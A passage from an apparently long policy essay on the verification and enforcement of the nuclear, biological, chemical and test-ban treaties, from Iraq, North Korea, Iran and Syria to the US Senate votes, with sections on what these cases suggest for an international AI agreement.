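Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and cheated. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter because the rules at the time focused on declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to open every site, and inspectors found a large weapons programme they had missed. The Council imposed these inspections on a country that had just lost a war, and few other cheats would face the same terms.

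The agency tightened its methods. In 1992 its board reaffirmed that it could demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared location. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which states also report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors may visit undeclared locations at short notice and take swabs that can pick up microscopic traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. A state that intends to cheat can decline to sign it, although refusing attracts suspicion.

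### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold waste from the extraction. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal under Article X. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

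The two countries reached a deal, the Agreed Framework, in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production, and inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for two power reactors and to supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The freeze lasted eight years, while the reactors fell far behind schedule. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. The oil shipments stopped, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors.

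On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, claiming that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993. Article X requires three months' notice, not the six that Finke gives. North Korea blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the IAEA. Many treaty members do not accept that the withdrawal was valid, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. The dispute has had little practical effect. The Security Council imposed no broad sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

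In North Korea, unlike in Iraq, inspections exposed a false declaration within months. The response failed because China and the United States could not agree on how hard to press North Korea, and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. The treaty's exit clause made matters worse by letting a cheat claim that it was free of its obligations and keep the technology it had acquired as a member. In 2009 the Security Council declared that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before it left, but no withdrawal has yet tested this.

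North Korea also gained from its first notice of withdrawal, in March 1993. It had been facing an awkward inspection, and nineteen months after giving notice it had a promise of two reactors and free oil. A state can therefore use an exit clause as a bargaining tool even if it never completes its withdrawal.

### Iran inside the treaty, inspectors outside

Iran has stayed in the treaty while keeping inspectors out of the most important sites. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council in 2006. Sanctions followed, then a 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States abandoned in 2018. The board again found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The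 United States joined the attack, and in twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

The strikes also ended the inspections there. By November 2026 the IAEA had not returned to any of the bombed sites and had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to the 90 per cent used in weapons. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten of the agency's "significant quantities". The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material.

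The agency also does not know exactly where a new Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. Davenport and Rostampour (2026), in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, think the council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China hold vetoes and reject the board's decision. In 2006 the council did demand that Iran halt some of its nuclear work. The inspectors' case against Iran is at least as strong now, so the difference is due to relations among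 the great powers.

Iran says that it will accept inspections again, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, and that it cannot discuss them while the American president threatens further attacks. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran has also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and has asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. Al-Monitor's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that at a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and argued that no technical obstacle keeps the inspectors away. Iran owes the agency access whatever its enemies do, but an inspector's report on where the uranium is would also help anyone planning another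 strike.

A faction in Iran's parliament wants to leave the treaty. When UN sanctions returned in September 2025, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would remain a member (Arms Control Today, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). A year later a member of parliament, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, proposed an urgent motion to withdraw, arguing that after two attacks membership brought Iran only harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a colleague on the national security committee, replied that Iran would stay, on instructions from higher officials. He argued that a country should leave only once it has a bomb, and that even debating withdrawal could be damaging. The Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026) reported both views.

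On 23 November the committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leadership decided on one, according to the Russian newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026). Unlike the Japanese navy in the 1930s, Iran's parliament apparently cannot force its government to act, so its bill gives the leadership a useful threat more than it challenges the leadership's authority.

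Two nuclear-armed states attacked Iran, which had stayed in the treaty and had no bomb, while nobody has attacked North Korea, which left the treaty and built bombs. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea's artillery protected it before it had nuclear weapons, but a government that feels threatened may overlook that and conclude that leaving and building a bomb is safer.

### Does inequality wear the treaty out?

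The members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015, in 2022 and again on 22 May 2026. Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this was the first time three conferences in a row had ended without agreement. The next conference is due in 2031.

The last dispute in 2026 was over the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and complained that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and never put the document to a decision.

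Before that, the five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, despite their quarrels. According to the United Nations, the passages that delegates removed or weakened included references to a successor to New START, the expired treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not mean a right to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) therefore blames the nuclear states' resistance as well as the war. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear states that they were wrong to expect others to keep renouncing the bomb while they neglected their own obligations.

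Resentful members have mostly stayed in the treaty but refused to let it be strengthened. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out any new inspection duties until the nuclear states made progress on disarmament, and Brazil has never accepted the Additional Protocol. Egypt has not accepted it either, and objects to Israel remaining outside the treaty. According to Finke, 95 states have signed a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

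Most members would gain nothing by leaving. A country that does not want a bomb would give up its neighbours' legal promise not to build one and make them suspicious. North Korea, the only state to leave, did so after inspectors caught it cheating, and the Iranians who want to follow it mainly cite the attacks on their country. So the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear members has done more to block reform than to drive members out.

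The wider record is good, though hard to interpret. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Downs and colleagues would object that compliance proves little when a member never wanted a bomb, which is probably true of most of the 191. South Korea and Taiwan did want one, but American protection and pressure were responsible for much of the restraint credited to the treaty.

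### The treaty as a model for AI

Wasil and colleagues treat the IAEA as one of their main models for overseeing AI. They suggest that, besides conducting inspections, an AI agency could reserve some board seats for the leading AI powers, as the IAEA does for advanced nuclear states, and attract members by sharing safe applications of the technology. They expect secrecy to be a problem, because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal trade or state secrets. They think governments will accept only as much openness as the danger seems to justify. They also warn that the agency would need technical experts who can keep up with rapid changes in AI.

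Finke argues that governments let foreign inspectors into their nuclear facilities, an unprecedented step, because they were convinced that a nuclear war would be unacceptable. His proposal for an AI treaty assumes that governments will come to see AI as comparably dangerous. As evidence, he cites a public statement by leading AI figures from the United States and China, but these people do not speak for their governments.

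Finke also doubts that the NPT's exit clause is a good precedent. Governments will want a way out of an AI agreement because their view of the technology may change quickly, but NPT members still disagree about whether North Korea's exit was valid. A clause that allows withdrawal over "extraordinary events" leaves each state to judge its own case. Finke would still include an exit clause if someone outside the agreement might catch up.

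Sharing the technology may be harder for AI than it was for nuclear energy. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring its enrichment. Iran's Bushehr reactor runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent. No similar measurement can separate safe AI models from dangerous ones, since the same weights can help a user design a medicine or attack a computer network. Even nuclear technology shared for peaceful use was sometimes misused, as when India used a reactor supplied by Canada to make a bomb. An AI agency could offer members supervised use of a model over the internet instead of a copy. It could then cut off a member that cheated, whereas nobody could remotely shut down North Korea's reactor, but members would have to trust whoever ran the servers.

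## The biological and chemical weapons treaties: secret programmes, inspections and industry

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all the others. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) each apply their ban equally to all members, but only the CWC has inspectors. They work for a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

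| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | almost 190 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | a handful of UN officials | about 500 |
| Checks | annual reports that nobody verifies | declarations, routine inspections, challenge inspections |
| Special limits on trade with non-members | none | yes, for listed chemicals |

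### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon closed the American biological weapons programme in 1969, after advisers told him the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union refused to allow inspections on its territory, and the United States and Britain accepted a treaty without them, partly because they thought they were giving up nothing of value.

A BWC member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block action. No member filed such a complaint until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. Since 1987 members have also promised to send annual reports on their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks, but only about half do.

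### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union was a founding member of the BWC and one of the three governments that keep its official text. While it was joining, it set up a new weapons organisation, Biopreparat. This was officially a civilian agency that made vaccines and medicines, but the Ministry of Defence paid for the weapons work and army officers ran the agency. Its real medical products gave each site a lawful reason to exist, and most employees knew only their own part of the work. Wasil and colleagues put Biopreparat's workforce at more than 50,000, though that is closer to the usual estimates for the whole Soviet programme.

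The army kept its own laboratories as well. In April 1979 anthrax broke out near one of them in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The KGB took away hospital records. The Soviet government blamed infected meat from the black market, and repeated this when the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980. Anthrax occurs in livestock in the region, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. The American government did not believe the Soviet explanation, but it had no right to inspect the laboratory and never took the case to the Security Council.

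Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Ken Alibek, the agency's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. The British and American governments at first raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, because they did not want to weaken him while negotiating with him over Germany and nuclear arms. British and American experts toured several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but Soviet officials continued to deny everything.

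Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and he ordered the weapons programme closed. Meselson then took a team to the city to interview the victims' families. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden from the KGB indicated that the victims had inhaled the bacteria rather than eaten infected meat. Outsiders took thirteen years to establish what had happened, and they could do so only with the help of two defectors and after the Soviet state had ended.

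Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits gradually stopped within a few years and Russia never opened its military laboratories. The American government still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons sites, and what he saw changed his mind. If Soviet leaders shared his assumption, the two countries were playing something like the assurance game, and early inspections might have both exposed the programme and removed a motive for it. But Alibek also reported that officials in Moscow wanted the delegation to accuse the Americans whatever it had found, so some of them evidently had other reasons to keep the programme going.

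### The inspection protocol that failed in 2001

The discoveries in Russia and Iraq persuaded many members that the BWC needed inspections. VEREX, a group of experts set up in 1991, only studied possible methods. A separate Ad Hoc Group of member states negotiated the draft protocol from 1995, although Wasil and colleagues credit it to VEREX. Under the draft, members would have declared their biodefence laboratories and certain other sites. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random, and a member could have requested an investigation of a suspicious site.

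On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that further changes could not save it. He argued that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", while honest companies and laboratories would risk losing their secrets. Meeting one objection would worsen the other, since inspections intrusive enough to catch more cheats would also expose more secrets. The two objections are compatible only if no level of inspection would catch enough cheats while protecting enough secrets. That may be true in biology, where a weapons programme can use ordinary laboratories and does not need a large stockpile. The protocol's supporters replied that visits would at least make cheating harder and riskier than it was with no checks.

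American drug companies had opposed routine visits for years through their trade association, PhRMA. They would accept an investigation after a specific accusation, but only if the governing council of the treaty's members first voted for it. Their most valuable secrets were production methods and strains of microbes, which a trained visitor might recognise. Russian experts had toured two Pfizer plants in 1994 under the 1992 agreement, and the experience hardened the industry's opposition.

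Defence officials did not want foreigners to learn which diseases the United States could not defend against. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects that the government had left out of its annual reports. Some arms control experts thought the projects came close to breaking the treaty.

It is hard to say how much the companies' opposition mattered. The new Bush administration distrusted arms control treaties in general. China, Iran and several other states also disliked parts of the draft, and the American refusal spared them having to reject it themselves. But even under the Clinton administration, which supported the protocol in principle, the commerce and defence departments had worked to weaken the visits. No powerful group in the United States was lobbying on the other side.

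### The current talks on the biological treaty

Members returned to verification only in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the BWC. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie. The agreed text binds no one unless delegates also agree on the rest.

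The remaining disputes are old. The United States has questioned wording that would describe verification measures as "legally-binding". India wants any measures to apply equally to all members. Russia and Iran have objected to the general direction of the draft, which most other delegations support. Export controls are still among the hardest issues, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also reports. Some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale.

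Even if the group agrees on everything, the BWC will not get inspectors soon. The draft would create a body to advise on science, another to organise assistance, and a further working group to discuss verification. The final negotiating session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates wonder whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

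Guthrie nonetheless considers the BWC a partial success, because biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. The ban probably helped by making such weapons disreputable, though most governments had little interest in them anyway, as with nuclear weapons.

### How the chemical treaty works

CWC members must declare any chemical weapons they hold and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch. They finished destroying all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Members must also declare the factories that make or use certain chemicals. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them.

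| | Civilian use | Duties of companies | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | almost none | very small quantities only, under close inspection | banned |
| **Schedule 2** | limited | declarations and inspections above set quantities | banned since 2000 |
| **Schedule 3** | large-scale | declarations and occasional inspections above higher quantities | allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use |

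Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, with some 5,000 sites eligible. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average site about once every twenty years, though they go more often to sites that handle the more dangerous chemicals.

Routine inspections cover only what governments have declared. For everything else, the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority (31 votes) within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover equipment and papers unrelated to the accusation, and it can delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country.

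No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has demanded a challenge inspection in more than 25 years. A state that demands one may have to reveal how it learned of the suspected site, and could expect a challenge in return. If the inspectors found nothing, a state that was cheating would look more innocent. The power to demand these inspections may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody knows how well it would work if used.

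### Why chemical companies supported inspections

During the 1980s Iraq made chemical weapons with materials and equipment from Western companies, and a German company helped Libya build a weapons plant. These scandals damaged the chemical industry's reputation, and governments responded with export controls. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the large American producers, decided that a treaty was coming anyway and that it would do better to help write one. Its experts advised the negotiators for more than a decade, and companies in several countries opened their plants for trial inspections.

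The rules were acceptable to chemical companies. The lists of chemicals and minimum quantities excluded most ordinary products, the OPCW had to protect business secrets, and inspected plants could shield equipment unrelated to the treaty. Inspections were also less of a burden for chemical companies than they would have been for drug companies. Chemical plants were large, governments already inspected them, and an inspector could check what a plant made without learning its most valuable secrets.

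The trade restrictions gave American companies a further reason to want the United States to join. If it stayed out, members would have to stop trading some chemicals with it, which the association estimated could lose the industry $600 million a year. That was only about 1 per cent of the industry's exports, but the companies that stood to lose it were well organised and had allies in the Republican Party. The draft protocol for biological weapons offered drug companies no similar benefit, only the burden of inspections. Trade restrictions can therefore create a faction in favour of joining, as well as put pressure on governments, which is how the ozone treaty used them.

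Frontier AI developers resemble both industries in some ways. An inspector who copied a model's weights would take the product itself, which is worse than anything the drug companies feared. Counting a data centre's chips or measuring its electricity use would reveal much less and would be closer to a chemical inspection. Wasil and colleagues also mention chips that would automatically alert an international authority to unauthorised code. AI companies disagree about limits, and those that would lose customers or chips if their country stayed outside a treaty are the most likely to support one.

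### The Senate vote of 1997

President George H. W. Bush signed the CWC in January 1993, a week before leaving office, but the Senate took more than four years to approve it. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee from 1995, opposed it. In September 1996 the Clinton administration called off a vote after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty.

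Several former defence secretaries also testified against the treaty. Opponents argued that inspectors could not reliably catch cheats, that the most dangerous states would never join, and that promises to share chemical technology would help Iran. Supporters replied that Congress had already ordered the American stockpile destroyed, so the treaty mainly required other countries to do the same.

The CWC was due to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, so the treaty would enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the United States had not ratified by then, it would have no seat on the Executive Council and no inspectors of its own in the OPCW, and its companies would face trade restrictions.

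President Clinton bargained for the necessary two-thirds majority. He agreed to merge two foreign policy agencies into the State Department, as Helms had long demanded. One of them had negotiated the treaty. The administration also accepted 28 conditions on American membership. Dole announced his support on 23 April. Clinton then assured Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, that he was prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other members used it to spread weapons technology. On 24 April the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour.

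Before the final vote, senators removed five further conditions that Helms wanted. One would have kept the United States out of the treaty until Russia ratified it, and another until a list of hostile states did. These two conditions would have let those countries decide whether the United States could join. Russia ratified in November 1997.

The accepted conditions limit inspections in the United States. American law forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis, and a 1998 act allows the president to refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. That power to refuse contradicts the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection. Challenge inspections are the treaty's strongest check, and they would be much weaker if other members claimed the same right.

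### Syria, a member that inspectors caught

Syria stayed outside the CWC for sixteen years, despite the trade restrictions. In August 2013 a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Syria joined the next month under pressure from the United States and from Russia, its ally (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

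Syria shipped its declared chemicals abroad for destruction in 2014, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared. But the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors have raised 26 issues about it since 2014 and resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme.

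The attacks also continued. L'Orient Today reports that UN and OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian government forces used chlorine and the nerve agent sarin in attacks that killed or injured thousands of people during the civil war. Syria and Russia denied it. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint UN and OPCW team that had been assigning blame. But OPCW members have no veto, and in June 2018 they voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself.

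OPCW investigators found in 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks with sarin and chlorine on the village of Latamenah in March 2017, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and correct its earlier declaration, and Syria did neither. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the members suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the OPCW. This was the first time they had imposed the penalty on any member, but it did Syria little harm. The United States had already bombed Syrian military sites in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018.

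Syria began to cooperate only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Inspectors returned in March 2025 and have visited more than 20 suspected sites with the new government's help. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Despite its cooperation, the government lacks full control. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

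On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights. The decision had 66 co-sponsors besides Qatar, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), and Newsday (2026) describes it as a reward for Syria's new openness. Under the 2021 decision, Syria first had to complete every step the council had demanded, and in May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none of them. But in November 2025 members had loosened that requirement by letting the council take partial progress into account. Loosening it seems reasonable, because the people who hid the weapons had lost power and their successors needed a reason to keep opening sites. By August inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the hidden bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for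 Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Great powers are harder to punish. The United States has accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in an election and faced American sanctions. But the OPCW initially called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and, as Wasil and colleagues note, did not open an official inspection.

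### Aum Shinrikyo, a group outside the treaties

Treaties bind states, but private groups have also used chemical weapons. The best-known case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. Aum had wealth, science graduates and front companies that bought its supplies. As a registered religious body, it also had tax privileges and some protection from official interference. It tried to make biological weapons too, but failed.

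Japan had belonged to the BWC since 1982. It had signed but not yet ratified the CWC, which was not in force anywhere. Even if the CWC had been in force, inspectors would probably not have found Aum's plant, because they visit sites that governments have declared, and Japan's government did not know about the plant. The trade rules would not have helped much, since Aum could buy what it needed inside Japan.

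The CWC might also have helped through domestic law. It requires each member to make chemical weapons a crime for everyone on its territory, and Japan had no specific law against making sarin until after the subway attack. Neighbours of Aum's compound complained of fumes in July 1994, and police found chemical traces nearby that autumn. But the police were wary of acting against a religious group. They planned a raid for 22 March 1995, and the attack came two days before that date. With a clear law, they might have acted months earlier, without help from foreign inspectors.

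In 2004 the UN Security Council extended this duty to every state, including those that had not joined the treaties. Resolution 1540 requires governments to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups, so how well it works depends on each country's police.

A compute cap on AI would have a similar gap. Inspectors might find a large data centre, but a small group that had downloaded a capable model's weights could run them on far less equipment. Only national laws and police could reach such a group, and they would be much more likely to prevent harm if they could stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights.

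## The nuclear test ban and the US-Russian missile treaties: failed ratification and withdrawal

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests, and both accepted that foreign inspectors would have to visit their territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three visits a year, but the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal.

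### Three inspections or seven

A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect. An underground test mainly shakes the ground, and seismologists could not always tell it from a small earthquake. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, Western and Soviet scientists agreed in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The scientists did not settle how to decide when a doubtful tremor justified an on-site inspection.

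American officials at first wanted 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors they expected in the Soviet Union. That implies about 100 tremors. If ten of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 visits would have a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, seven visits 53 per cent and three visits 27 per cent. Inspectors could improve these odds by using intelligence to choose sites, but no number of visits separated a safe treaty from an unsafe one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

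The two sides also disagreed about how many inspections the United States had offered. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had discussed numbers with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet side apparently understood that two to four visits would be enough, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev accepted the supposed offer in December 1962, and Kennedy had to correct him in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). The United States came down to seven in February, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six. By July Khrushchev would not allow any inspections.

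Khrushchev said that the inspectors would be spies. He had some grounds, because President Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Kennedy offered precautions to stop inspectors from spying on the way to a site. But Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position", and these precautions would not have removed that worry. Kennedy had little room to accept fewer inspections. The heads of the American armed forces wanted to keep testing, and conservative Republicans in the Senate demanded a system that would catch any cheating.

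The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests without inspectors. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground. China and France refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France conducted 50.

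### The trade-off between transparency and security

Khrushchev's fear illustrates the transparency-security trade-off described in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Checks must be strong enough to expose cheating, but checks that strong may also expose military secrets.

Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. A secret programme costs *k* and succeeds in a given period with probability *λ*. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*. Let *G* be the cheat's gain from arming successfully and *S* the most that the deal can be worth to it, both compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed. Leaving out the discount for delay, the state complies if

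[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the chance that cheating ends the deal, through success or discovery, multiplied by what the cheat then loses. The right side is the cheat's expected gain minus the cost. If *λ* is 10 per cent, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10, the right side is 3, and the chance of detection has to be at least 22 per cent. The deal needs no inspectors if spies and satellites can achieve that. Otherwise, inspections have to make up the difference without revealing so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or outbuild its rival than to keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no deal is possible.

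This helps explain why the naval treaties didn't need inspectors, since spies could count battleships. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off, but this assumes the United States would have left Saddam in power once it was satisfied about his weapons.

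They also argue that domestic opposition to arms control results mostly from the trade-off, because each side refuses inspections thorough enough to satisfy the other's hawks. This explanation fits the 1963 test ban well. Daley expects a similar cycle if governments monitor AI training. Fear of spying would limit inspectors' access, and opponents at home would use the remaining doubts about compliance to demand more of it.

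### A treaty that needs 44 named states

Talks on a complete ban succeeded only after the Cold War, producing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. The negotiating conference in Geneva worked by consensus, so India could block the text, and did so in August 1996. The treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts this unusual route.

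The test ban treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on an attached list have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* explains that these were the states with nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia insisted on such a rule, mainly so that India could not keep testing after they had stopped. India objected that other countries were trying to coerce it and has never signed the treaty.

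Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified. The other nine are:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel |
| Ratified, then revoked its ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, Pakistan, North Korea |

In 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the test ban treaty, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). This brought the treaty no closer to taking effect, because Tonga is not one of the 44 listed states that must all ratify first. That rule protects each of the 44 from being bound while another stays free to test. It also gives each of them a veto and lets a reluctant government wait for its rival, as Pakistan can with India and China can with the United States. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states, and the ozone treaty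 also had a threshold that no single state could block.

### The Senate vote of 1999

President Clinton signed the CTBT in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, who had also fought the chemical treaty, refused to hold hearings. Democrats demanded a debate, and in the autumn of 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly agreed to hold one, followed by a vote. The treaty's supporters realised they would lose and asked to postpone the vote. A majority of senators favoured a postponement, but a few Republicans insisted on voting. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 51 votes against and 48 in favour, short of the 67 it needed.

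Opponents argued that a ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that rivals would cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Senate had approved the chemical treaty in 1997 despite similar doubts. But no industry stood to lose money if the Senate rejected the test ban, and the ban could not take effect without the United States anyway, so senators risked little by voting against it.

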